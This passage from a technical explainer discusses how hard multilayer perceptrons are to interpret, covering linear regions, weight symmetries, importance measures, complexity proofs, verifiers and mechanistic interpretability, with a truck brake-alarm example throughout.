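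Two million is an upper limit, however. An MLP with 21 inputs and hidden layers of 32 and 16 units has 1,249 parameters, far too few to set two million effects independently. Most of the possible interactions may be negligible in a given network, but an engineer cannot tell from the weights which ones matter, whereas an EBM includes a list of its interacting pairs.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that neural networks are hard to interpret mainly because their dense connections let many inputs take part in high-order interactions. If so, removing connections should help. The paper mentions neural additive models, which give each input its own small network and add up the results. These are GAMs whose curves come from networks, and they cannot represent the two-flag alarm. FICO, which sells credit-scoring software,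 describes in its *Deep Dive* page a network in which each hidden unit may combine at most two inputs, but gives no figures for the effect on accuracy.

### One formula for each region

There is a way to get an exact linear formula out of a ReLU network. For any one case, each hidden unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off (it outputs 0). As long as no unit switches, ReLU does nothing except delete the units that are off, and the remaining layers multiply out into a single linear layer. For network A, this gives three formulas:

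- 0 if x₁ + x₂ is below 0
- x₁ + x₂ if it is between 0 and 1
- 2 − x₁ − x₂ if it is above 1.

An engineer could do the same for one truck in the brake example. The resulting linear model would have 11 weights and a constant, and the engineer could read it like any other. It would reproduce the network's score for that truck before any final S-shaped function is applied.

The formula holds only within its region, the set of inputs that switch on the same hidden units. Suppose the flags in A are 0.5 and 0.45. The local formula is x₁ + x₂, and the output is 0.95. If x₁ rises by 0.2, the formula gives 1.15, but the network outputs 0.85, because x₁ + x₂ has passed 1 and the second unit has switched on. An engineer who wants to know the effect of a different sensor reading therefore has to check whether the new input is in the same region.

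Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied how many regions networks have. For one hidden layer of m units and n inputs, with weights chosen at random, they give the standard result

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. With 32 hidden units and 11 inputs, this comes to about 237 million regions. Most of them would contain no data from the 107 trucks.

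The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but Hanin and Rolnick showed that typical networks have far fewer. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in two dimensions, a task that should favour having many regions. The predicted number before training was about 96²/2 = 4,608. The number usually rose during training, but never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value. In networks trained on images of handwritten digits, a straight line through the space of possible images crossed roughly 96 regions, one for each hidden unit.

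These counts are small only compared with the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate is the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, divided by a factorial, so it grows steeply as inputs are added. Two inputs gave thousands of regions, and a maintenance model may have 20 inputs or more. The number of regions alone doesn't measure how hard a network is to follow, though, because neighbouring regions can have similar formulas, and crossing the border between them then matters little.

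An EBM can also have many pieces, with more than 11,000 steps in its curves if it has 11 inputs and 1,024 bins for each. But each step depends on one input, so a person can see all the steps for temperature on one graph. A leaf of a decision tree is also a region, and its borders are simple conditions such as "more than one replaced sector". In an MLP with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, a region can take up to 48 conditions to define, about as many as the 50 in Kovalerchuk and colleagues' tree branch, and each condition normally involves all the inputs.

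Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, adds that the only general way to tell which units an input activates is to run it through the network. An explanation that starts from the list of active units therefore assumes the step that most needs explaining. Sharkey calls standard MLP layers "non-decomposable" for this reason and proposes a different kind of layer that avoids the problem.

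### Different weights for the same behaviour

Networks A and B give the same output for all four combinations of flags, so testing those four cases could not distinguish them. Their outputs can differ for values in between. If the valve is half open and both sensors read 0.5, A gives 1 and sounds the alarm, while B gives 0, which is correct because the sensors agree.

If there were only two inputs, the engineer could find this mistake by plotting each network's output for every pair of readings, but 21 inputs are too many to plot this way. In an EBM, the engineer could still look at the surface for these two sensors, although other pair terms might also involve either sensor.

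Training produces differences of this kind. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on the exclusive-or rule from random starting weights. They obtained six distinct networks in two families. Both families solved the task, but they computed different functions.

Theiss and colleagues also measured how similar the hidden layer's values were for each pair of inputs, and found almost no correlation between the patterns of similarity in the two families. The table above shows why this measure can mislead. In A, the two cases with one flag on look identical because the hidden units have the same values for both. In B, those two cases look unrelated, and the case with both flags on looks identical to the case with none.

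The hidden layers of larger networks can differ this much even when the networks compute exactly the same function. For example, adding a hidden unit with an output weight of zero changes the hidden layer but none of the predictions. Theiss and colleagues proved that certain extra requirements, such as choosing the smallest possible weights, can remove this freedom. Their results cover networks with one hidden layer, and an engineer relying on them would need to know that training had met the requirements.

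Swapping two units in a hidden layer of an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. A layer of d units has d! possible orders, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the number for a whole MLP as the product over its hidden layers. For hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, this is 32! × 16!, or about 5.5 × 10⁴⁸ arrangements of the same network.

The size of a weight in a ReLU network is also partly arbitrary. Take the hidden unit from the brake example, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. If the engineer multiplies all three by 10, the unit outputs 3 instead of 0.3. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 restores the original prediction, so a weight of 20 need not matter more than a weight of 2. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor for every hidden unit,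 and notes that S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid and tanh do not allow this rescaling. With tanh, the sign of one weight means nothing on its own, because the engineer can reverse the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it without changing the prediction, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

The weights in a linear model also change with the units of measurement, but the engineer knows those units, while nobody knows what a hidden unit in an MLP measures. If a maintenance team retrains its MLP every year, hidden unit 7 in the new network may have nothing to do with hidden unit 7 in the old one. After an EBM is retrained, its temperature curve still shows how temperature contributes to the prediction.

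Reordering and rescaling are probably the least serious of these obstacles, because a convention can deal with them. The team could scale every unit's incoming weights to the same total size and match up similar units before comparing two networks. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, a network's weights can be reconstructed from its behaviour, except for the order and scale of its units. The paper also describes four ways that other, hidden symmetries can arise, so the convention will not always be enough.

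### Attempts to read the weights directly

Researchers have tried to calculate the importance of each input from a network's weights since at least 1991, when Garson proposed an algorithm that ignores the signs of the weights. It takes each input's share of the weights going into a hidden unit and combines the shares across units. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* explains that the algorithm is based on the idea that larger weights carry stronger signals, and that the result does not show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. For networks A and B, Garson's algorithm gives each flag an importance of 50%, which is reasonable but does not help anyone work out when the alarm sounds.

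At least two versions of the formula are in use. The version in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* cancels out the output weights, so a hidden unit with almost no influence on the prediction counts as much as any other. The version in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* multiplies each unit's shares by the size of its output weight, so the result depends on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit. Suppose one hidden unit has incoming weights of 3 and 1, another has 1 and 3, and both have an output weight of 1 and no bias. Each input gets 50%. If the engineer divides the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplies its output weight by 10, the network makes the same predictions, but the inputs now get about 70% and 30%.

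Olden's connection-weight method multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, keeping their signs, and adds up the products. Rescaling a unit does not affect these products. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested the method on simulated data, so they knew the true importance of each input. The average similarity between the true ranking and the method's ranking was 0.92. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, then the most common in ecology, scored lowest. Olden had helped to develop the connection-weight method, so this was not an independent test.

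Olden's method fails on the two-flag alarm. In A, the products for each flag are 1 × 1 and 1 × (−2), which add up to −1. This suggests that both flags always work against the alarm. In B, the products are 1 and −1, which add up to 0 and suggest that neither flag matters. The sum of the products is the true slope only where every hidden unit is on. In A, this happens when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and in B it never happens. If the activation functions are linear, there are no separate regions and the method is exact. As *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes, an engineer can then read contributions directly from the combined coefficients. Olden's method should therefore work best on networks that behave almost like linear models, which also have the least need for a hidden layer.

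Neither method has become standard. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses Olden's method but says that no method of this kind is considered a gold standard. Garson's method is still used despite its poor result. For example, *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* uses it to rank the input currents of a chemical sensor.

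Tsang and colleagues looked for interactions instead. They proved that inputs can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit, directly or through earlier layers. All the inputs to an ordinary MLP do this, so the researchers also needed to measure how strong each interaction is. To score a pair of inputs, they take the smaller of the pair's two weights into each unit in the first hidden layer, ignoring signs. They multiply it by an upper limit on that unit's influence on the output, which they calculate from the sizes of all the later weights, and add up the results over the layer. A penalty on large weights during training helps remove unneeded connections.

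They tested this on ten invented formulas with ten inputs each. The score ranked true pairs above false ones with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best competing method, which was tree-based and much slower. For a plain MLP, the AUC for individual formulas ranged from 0.79 to 1.

Some of the errors came from the network itself, because a plain MLP can represent the separate effects of two inputs through a shared hidden unit, which makes them look like an interaction. Tsang and colleagues added a small separate network for each input to capture these effects. This raised the AUC from 0.85 to nearly 1 on one formula, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another, where the small networks also captured part of a real interaction.

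The method also has trouble with interactions among three or more inputs. It often reports three pairwise interactions, such as those in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, as a single three-way interaction. Correlated inputs can cause it to miss interactions or report false ones, and readings from sensors on the same machine are often correlated.

Because the score ignores signs, it can also miss cancellation. If the plus sign in network B becomes a minus, the two units add up to x₁ − x₂, which contains no interaction, but the pair's score is 2 with either sign. Tsang and colleagues describe a similar example and consider it highly unlikely that trained weights would cancel exactly. Partial cancellation seems more plausible and would also inflate the score.

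Even a correct list of interactions does not show how each one affects the prediction. An engineer cannot tell from a high score for two sensors whether the alarm sounds when they agree or when they differ. To decide how many interactions to keep, Tsang and colleagues fitted an additive model with a term for each one, and added terms until it predicted about as well as the full network. For California house prices, two pairs were enough, the stronger being longitude with latitude, and an engineer could plot both. Hourly bicycle rentals took 12 interactions with an average of almost five inputs each, and a letter-recognition task took one interaction among all 16 inputs, which is too many to plot.

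## Can it be proved that multilayer perceptrons are harder to explain?

Every current method for reading an MLP's weights has gaps, but someone might invent a better one. A proof could show that, for certain kinds of explanation, no method can be fast for every MLP. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) gave such proofs in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question about individual predictions, if answering the question is an easier kind of computing problem for the first class. By this definition, decision trees and single perceptrons are more interpretable than MLPs on most of the questions they studied. The proofs rest on assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

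### Four questions about an alarm

Barceló and colleagues treat a model as a function from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. Suppose a single perceptron monitors a truck's air supply through four such readings. Low pressure in a brake circuit adds 4 points, a compressor that runs too often adds 3, an overdue service adds 2 and cold weather adds 1. The alarm sounds at 5 points or more. On one truck all four readings are "yes", so the total is 10. An engineer could ask four questions about this alarm:

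- What is the smallest number of readings that would have to change to cancel it? The answer is two. Without the low pressure the total is still 6, but without the busy compressor as well it drops to 3.
- What is the smallest set of readings that guarantees the alarm, whatever the other readings are? Researchers call any set with this guarantee a *sufficient reason*. No single reading is enough here, but low pressure and the busy compressor give 7 points between them.
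- Does a particular set guarantee the alarm? The busy compressor and the overdue service do, with exactly 5 points. The busy compressor and cold weather do not.
- How often does the alarm sound among all the cases that share certain readings? If the pressure is low, it sounds in seven of the eight combinations of the other three readings.

Sufficient reasons are useful when an engineer distrusts a sensor. If the thermometer on this truck is broken, the alarm still stands, because low pressure and the busy compressor guarantee it. One alarm can have several sufficient reasons, and four pairs of readings each guarantee this one.

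### How hard the questions are

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, n. A polynomial-time algorithm takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no readings takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra reading doubles the work.

A problem is in NP if someone with the right evidence can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time. "Can two changes cancel this alarm?" is an example, because anyone who knows the two changes can run the model on the new readings. A problem is in coNP if someone with the right evidence can confirm a "no" answer in polynomial time. "Does this set of readings guarantee the alarm?" is an example, because one counterexample is enough to show that it does not.

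The class Σ2p combines NP and coNP. The question "Are there two readings that guarantee the alarm?" can be of this type, because even after someone names the two readings, checking the guarantee may be a coNP problem. The class #P covers counting problems, such as how many combinations of readings set off the alarm. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any complete problem in these four classes.

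Barceló and colleagues compared MLPs with ReLU hidden units to single perceptrons and free binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge, and no path through it tests the same input twice.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Single perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that cancels the alarm | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
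| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ2p-complete |
| Whether a given set is a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of cases with given readings that trigger the alarm | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a perceptron, a computer can answer the first three questions by doing little more than sorting the readings by their points, as in the truck example. For a decision tree, it can check a sufficient reason by following every path that agrees with the given readings and seeing whether each path ends in an alarm.

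Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for an ordinary decision tree. Each candidate set is easy to check, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of readings. An engineer can avoid this problem by settling for a set from which no reading can be dropped. To find one, a computer starts with all the readings and removes them one at a time, putting back any whose removal breaks the guarantee. The result depends on the order of removal, so another order might give a smaller set.

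Decision diagrams are more interpretable than MLPs on all four questions, and perceptrons are more interpretable than MLPs on three. On the fourth, counting, perceptrons and MLPs are in the same complexity class. However, a polynomial-time method can approximate the count for a perceptron as closely as the user likes, and can find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible in polynomial time for MLPs in general.

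### Why hidden layers make the questions harder

Hidden ReLU units can carry out logical operations. If the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) computes "x₁ or x₂". A computer can turn any logical formula into an MLP in polynomial time by connecting such units, whereas a single perceptron cannot represent even the two-flag alarm.

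Questions about MLPs are therefore at least as hard as the corresponding questions about formulas. The best-known NP-complete problem is deciding whether any combination of values makes a formula true. For any such formula, we can build an MLP that sounds an alarm whenever the formula is true. In a case where the alarm is silent, the empty set of readings is a sufficient reason for the silence only if no combination of values makes the formula true. A fast way to check sufficient reasons for MLPs would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be true.

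To study the smallest input change that alters a model's output, Barceló and colleagues used the vertex cover problem. As an equivalent, suppose every pipe in a plant has a valve at each end, one valve can serve several pipes, and all the valves are open. An alarm sounds until every pipe has at least one closed valve. Finding the smallest number of valves that must be closed to stop the alarm is NP-complete, and an MLP with a few layers can represent this alarm.

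These proofs need only a few layers, so they do not show that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. To compare the two, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the problem as a separate and usually small quantity, in this case the number of changes allowed. They showed that MLPs with 3t + 3 layers are more interpretable than MLPs with 9t + 27 layers, for every positive whole number t. With t = 1, this compares 6 layers with 36.

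The result covers only the smallest-change question. Its proof assumes that each weight has a limited number of digits and that a certain series of complexity classes gets harder at each step. The result does not apply to choosing between one and two hidden layers, which is the more likely choice for a small maintenance model.

### When glass-box models become hard too

A linear model can lose much of its advantage when the question changes. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied questions about a model's behaviour over all cases. In maintenance, one such question is which sensors an operator could disconnect without ever changing an alarm. The remaining sensors would be a sufficient reason for every prediction. Checking such a set is coNP-complete for both perceptrons and MLPs, so hidden layers don't change the complexity class of this problem. For decision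 diagrams, the check still takes polynomial time.

The truck example shows that a perceptron's weights do not always reveal whether an input can change its output. If the alarm needed 9 points instead of 5, cold weather would still add a point, but it could never make a difference, because the other readings would have to total exactly 8 and no combination of 4, 3 and 2 does. With dozens of large weights, searching for such a total is a hard problem called subset sum.

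This difficulty depends on the inputs being yes-or-no. If every reading could take any value between 0 and 1, each input with a non-zero weight would matter in some case, as long as the alarm was not always on or always off. Bassan and colleagues say that many of their results carry over to real-valued inputs, but an engineer with a linear model of continuous readings can tell which inputs matter from the weights.

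Some questions are easier to answer over all cases than for a single prediction. The number of minimal sufficient reasons for a single prediction can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but over all cases there is only one minimal set. Finding the smallest set over all cases therefore takes polynomial time for decision diagrams and is coNP-complete for MLPs, compared with Σ2p-complete for a single MLP prediction. However, determining whether changing a certain reading always changes the prediction is still harder for MLPs than for perceptrons.

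Sufficient reasons also have to hold for combinations of readings that could never occur. If the engine drives the compressor, for example, no truck has a running compressor and a stopped engine, yet that combination could prevent a set of readings from counting as a sufficient reason. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) analysed the effect of using a second model to filter out unrealistic cases. If the second model is an MLP, the smallest-change, smallest-reason and counting questions become as hard for decision diagrams and perceptrons as they are for MLPs. If both models are perceptrons, finding the smallest change is already NP-complete. If both are decision diagrams, the complexity does not rise, so an operator who can write down the impossible combinations as a small tree keeps the advantage of a readable model.

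Combining several readable models can also make them hard to explain. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, in which several models vote on each prediction. They asked the same four questions, and also how hard it is to calculate Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. With no limit on the number of models, ensembles of trees and ensembles of linear models are as hard to explain as MLPs on the original four questions, even when each model is very small.

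Limiting the number of models makes explanations easier to compute for trees but not for linear models. With only a few trees, a computer can go through every way of picking one leaf from each. Three trees with 20 leaves each give 8,000 combinations, while 100 such trees give more than 10¹³⁰. If the number of trees is fixed, every question except finding the smallest sufficient reason can be answered in polynomial time. With just two linear models, finding the smallest change is already NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, because the two thresholds together can force a total to equal an exact number, which is again the subset sum problem.

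Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones for computing explanations, but an engineer who has to read the trees may prefer short paths.

An EBM with yes-or-no inputs and no pair terms is equivalent to a perceptron, because each of its curves has only two values. Pair terms can make it much harder to explain. In the pipe example, an EBM with pair terms could add one point for each pipe whose valves are both open, and sound the alarm at one point or more. Finding the smallest change is NP-complete for this model too. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) also reports that the difficulty for additive models depends on whether splines, boosted trees or neural networks supply the curves, and on what values the inputs can take.

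### What the proofs leave open

The theorems show that, in the worst case, MLPs become hard to explain as they grow, but a particular trained network may be much easier to explain. Small models can also be easier to explain. A model with 11 yes-or-no readings has only 2,048 possible cases, so a computer could run even an MLP on all of them almost instantly and answer all four questions. Most sensor readings are continuous, so their possible cases can't be listed this way, but a maintenance model may still have few hidden units.

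The theorems also do not measure human understanding, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A perceptron with 2,000 inputs counts as easy on three of their four questions, although nobody could work through it by hand. The two-unit networks for the two-flag alarm belong to the hardest class of models in the table, but a person can check them in a minute. The results are most relevant to an engineer who wants a computer to answer a precise question about an alarm and guarantee that the answer is right.

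### How large a network current tools can explain

To find a sufficient reason for an MLP with continuous inputs, researchers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input change within stated limits alters the prediction. The verifier calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the prediction can change, it picks a hidden unit that could be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases and tries again. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every such unit. An explanation normally takes many such proofs, because the program frees the inputs step by step to see which it can leave out.

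In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) computed verified explanations faster by reusing work from one proof to the next. They tested four networks on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

| Hidden ReLU units | Largest change allowed per pixel | Average time per image | Pixels in the explanation | Of these, unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 21 seconds | 71 | Not listed separately |
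| 100 | 0.2 | 48 seconds | 83 | Not listed separately |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 minutes | 255 | 94 |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 74 minutes | 457 | 249 |

The unit counts for the two larger networks refer to slightly bigger colour images. A pixel is unresolved if the verifier ran out of time before proving it unnecessary or finding a counterexample. The results for the largest network come from only three images, and its developers had trained it to resist small changes, which makes proofs easier. Even so, its average explanation included more than half of the image, which would hardly help a person see why the network chose a digit.

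Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, save time by merging hidden units that behave alike and tracking the largest error this could cause. Any sufficient reason for the smaller network is then also one for the original. If a proof fails on the smaller network, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from about six and a half hours to just under three hours for traffic signs.

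They also tested two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient reasons by sampling inputs but don't prove that the reasons they find are sufficient. On three image datasets, the reasons these methods found were sufficient for at most 25% of the images, so an engineer who needs a guarantee cannot rely on sampling.

The guarantees from both verification methods are narrower than those in the theorems, because they cover only limited changes to the other inputs. If readings are scaled from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.1, a set of readings might guarantee the alarm as long as every other sensor is off by no more than a tenth of its range. A sensor that fails and reads zero could be off by much more. For a forecast of remaining useful life, Bassan and colleagues suggest asking which readings keep the forecast within a chosen margin, such as 10 cycles.

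An MLP with 11 inputs and 48 hidden units has far fewer inputs than De Palma and colleagues' two smallest networks, and its number of hidden units falls between theirs. Current tools could therefore probably explain its alarms within a minute. This estimate extrapolates from images, although De Palma and colleagues expect their method to behave similarly on other kinds of data. The engineer would learn which readings are enough to keep the alarm on, but not how much each one contributed. The transformer that flagged the Ford trucks is harder to explain, because De Palma and colleagues' method handles only feedforward ReLU networks, and they say that extending it to other designs will first require better verifiers.

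## What have researchers found inside small multilayer perceptrons?

A verifier can prove which readings keep an MLP's alarm on, but the proof doesn't show how the hidden units, usually called neurons, produce the alarm. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find this out by studying a network's weights and its activations, the values the neurons take. In small MLPs, they have found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and thousands of different explanations for a single network. Some researchers have therefore changed the MLP's design to make it easier to interpret.

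### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network's behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if no other meets the same criteria. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or, the rule behind the two-flag alarm. An explanation had to specify which logic gates (such as "and" and "or") the network uses and which units implement them. The network was small enough for a computer to try a very large number of possible explanations.

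They used two search strategies. The *circuit-first* strategy looks for a part of the network that does the job alone, and then interprets it:

1. The computer lists the circuits, which are parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output.
2. It deletes everything outside a circuit and runs the rest on the test cases. If the answers are all correct, it keeps the circuit.
3. It goes through the circuit layer by layer and looks for a cut-off that splits each unit's activations into "off" and "on". Each possible cut-off makes the unit a different logic gate.
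4. It keeps every combination of gates that is consistent from the inputs to the output.

In network A, for example, the first hidden unit has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four combinations of flags. The unit is an "or" gate if the cut-off is 0.5 and an "and" gate if it is 1.5. The "and" reading fails here because both hidden units would be off when either one flag or no flag was on, and the output has to differ between those cases. In a network with more units, more readings are consistent with the outputs.

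The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that followed the rule perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, which makes 45,543 explanations.

Researchers using the *algorithm-first* strategy start with a formula for the rule, such as "at least one flag is on, and not both", and look for units that match its intermediate steps. To test whether a unit represents "both flags are on", they run the network with both flags on and record the unit's value. They then run the network with one flag on but force the unit to the recorded value. They make the same substitution in the formula and compare its output with the network's. The match is perfect if the outputs agree for every pair of cases. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

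The totals exaggerate the conflict between these explanations, because some explanations hardly differ. In another network of the same design, described in the paper's appendix, four of 56 possible formulas matched. Two of the four are "at least one flag is on, and not both" and "it is false that both flags are on or neither is". These are logically equivalent step by step, and they match the same pairs of units with "on" and "off" swapped. Some pairs of circuit-first readings of this network differ only on a combination of activations that never occurs.

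Other differences between readings are real. One circuit in the same network has two units, C and D, in its second hidden layer. In one reading, C is on when the flags match, and the output reverses C. In another, D is on when the flags differ, and the output copies D. Both readings fit all the cases, but they differ on which unit determines the alarm. They also use different cut-offs for C, 0.151 and 0.397, so an activation of 0.3 would count as "on" in one reading and "off" in the other.

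### Larger networks and harder tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first numbers are lower limits, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. None of the networks they trained had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match.

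The researchers trained networks with three units per layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, probably because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for duplicating a step. Training to a lower error made little difference. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

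They also trained a larger MLP, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 units, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they searched only the last part, which takes three values as input and has two hidden layers of three units. This part contained 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the first part could be joined to any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuits or at least 3,209. This is weaker evidence about large networks than it may seem, because the part they searched was about as small as the exclusive-or network.

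Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it helps people predict or control the network. All 45,543 explanations give the same answer to an engineer who only wants to know whether the alarm sounds when both flags are on. But they differ on which unit to change, which an engineer would need to know to repair a fault in the network.

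Choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and the researchers doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject an explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every unit and to give a causal reason for leaving any out. They also consider that no criterion may ever single out one explanation. Physicists, for instance, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

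*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives a similar warning about language models. Researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests by shifting its activations along one direction. This doesn't prove that the model represents refusal only along that direction, since other structures may have the same effect.

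### Neurons that respond to several things

A network would be easiest to explain if it had one neuron for each meaningful thing, such as "low brake pressure" or "worn compressor". But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to two or more things that seem unrelated. An engineer who sees a high activation in such a neuron cannot tell which one caused it, and changing the neuron affects how the network responds to each of them.

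In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed the *superposition hypothesis* to explain this. In this theory, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If there are more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so features have to share neurons.

For example, three features can share two neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with no ReLU, and the features point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When several features are present, their directions add up. To measure a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products and applies ReLU.

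| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Sums for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer represents a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two features occur together, it represents each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Sharing neurons therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two. A layer with hundreds of neurons has room for many more directions that are almost at right angles, so the features interfere less.

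The hypothesis is plausible, but Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has established it for large language models. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, because they can have other causes. The survey cites 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found an example of this in a small MLP. The network had 16 yes-or-no inputs and one hidden layer of 16 neurons. The researchers grouped the inputs into eight pairs and trained the network to output "yes" if both inputs in any pair were on. Eight neurons would have been enough, one for each pair, but training spread the pairs over overlapping groups of neurons. One neuron responded to four of the eight pairs.

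The network still worked because the groups did not overlap much. Inputs 3 and 11 were a pair, and both fed positively into the same six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 were not a pair and shared only two of these neurons, so switching them on together gave a much weaker signal. Another neuron, with a negative output weight, then cancelled much of that signal.

Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds such arrangements because there are many more of them than arrangements with one neuron per pair, though they say this needs more evidence. If they are right, adding neurons may not make an MLP easier to interpret. Their network had twice as many neurons as it needed, but they were still polysemantic.

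The researchers could nevertheless work out the pairs from the weights by ignoring their signs and matching each input with the one whose weights into the hidden layer were most similar. With enough training data, this almost always recovered all the pairs. The result doesn't contradict Méloux and colleagues, because the pairs are a fact about which inputs produce a "yes", and anyone can check them by running the network. The task was also unusually well suited to the method, which assumes that every input has exactly one partner. A temperature reading, for example, might interact with several other sensors or none.

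### Layers that multiply

The layer that Sharkey suggested using in place of a standard MLP layer is an existing design called the *bilinear layer*. Each of its hidden units multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs instead of applying ReLU to one:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here x is a column of inputs, W and V are tables of weights with one row for each hidden unit, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Multiplying out the two sums gives a term for every pair of inputs, including each input with itself. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so the coefficients for each pair can be added up over all the units. They form a single table, Q, and the output is

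xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The right-hand side follows from a standard result in linear algebra. Each v is an eigenvector of Q and represents a pattern of weights over the inputs. Each λ is the corresponding eigenvalue and gives the strength and sign of that pattern's effect. A pattern's contribution is the weighted sum of the inputs, squared and then multiplied by λ. These contributions add up exactly to the output, unlike the contributions of individual inputs in a ReLU network.

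The two-flag alarm needs only one bilinear unit, with weights of 1 and −1 in both W and V. Its output is (x₁ − x₂)². The table Q has 1 where a flag is paired with itself and −1 where the two flags are paired with each other. Its eigenvalues are 2, for the pattern (0.71, −0.71), and zero. An engineer can see from this that the alarm depends only on the difference between the sensors. If the valve is half open and both sensors read 0.5, the output is correctly 0.

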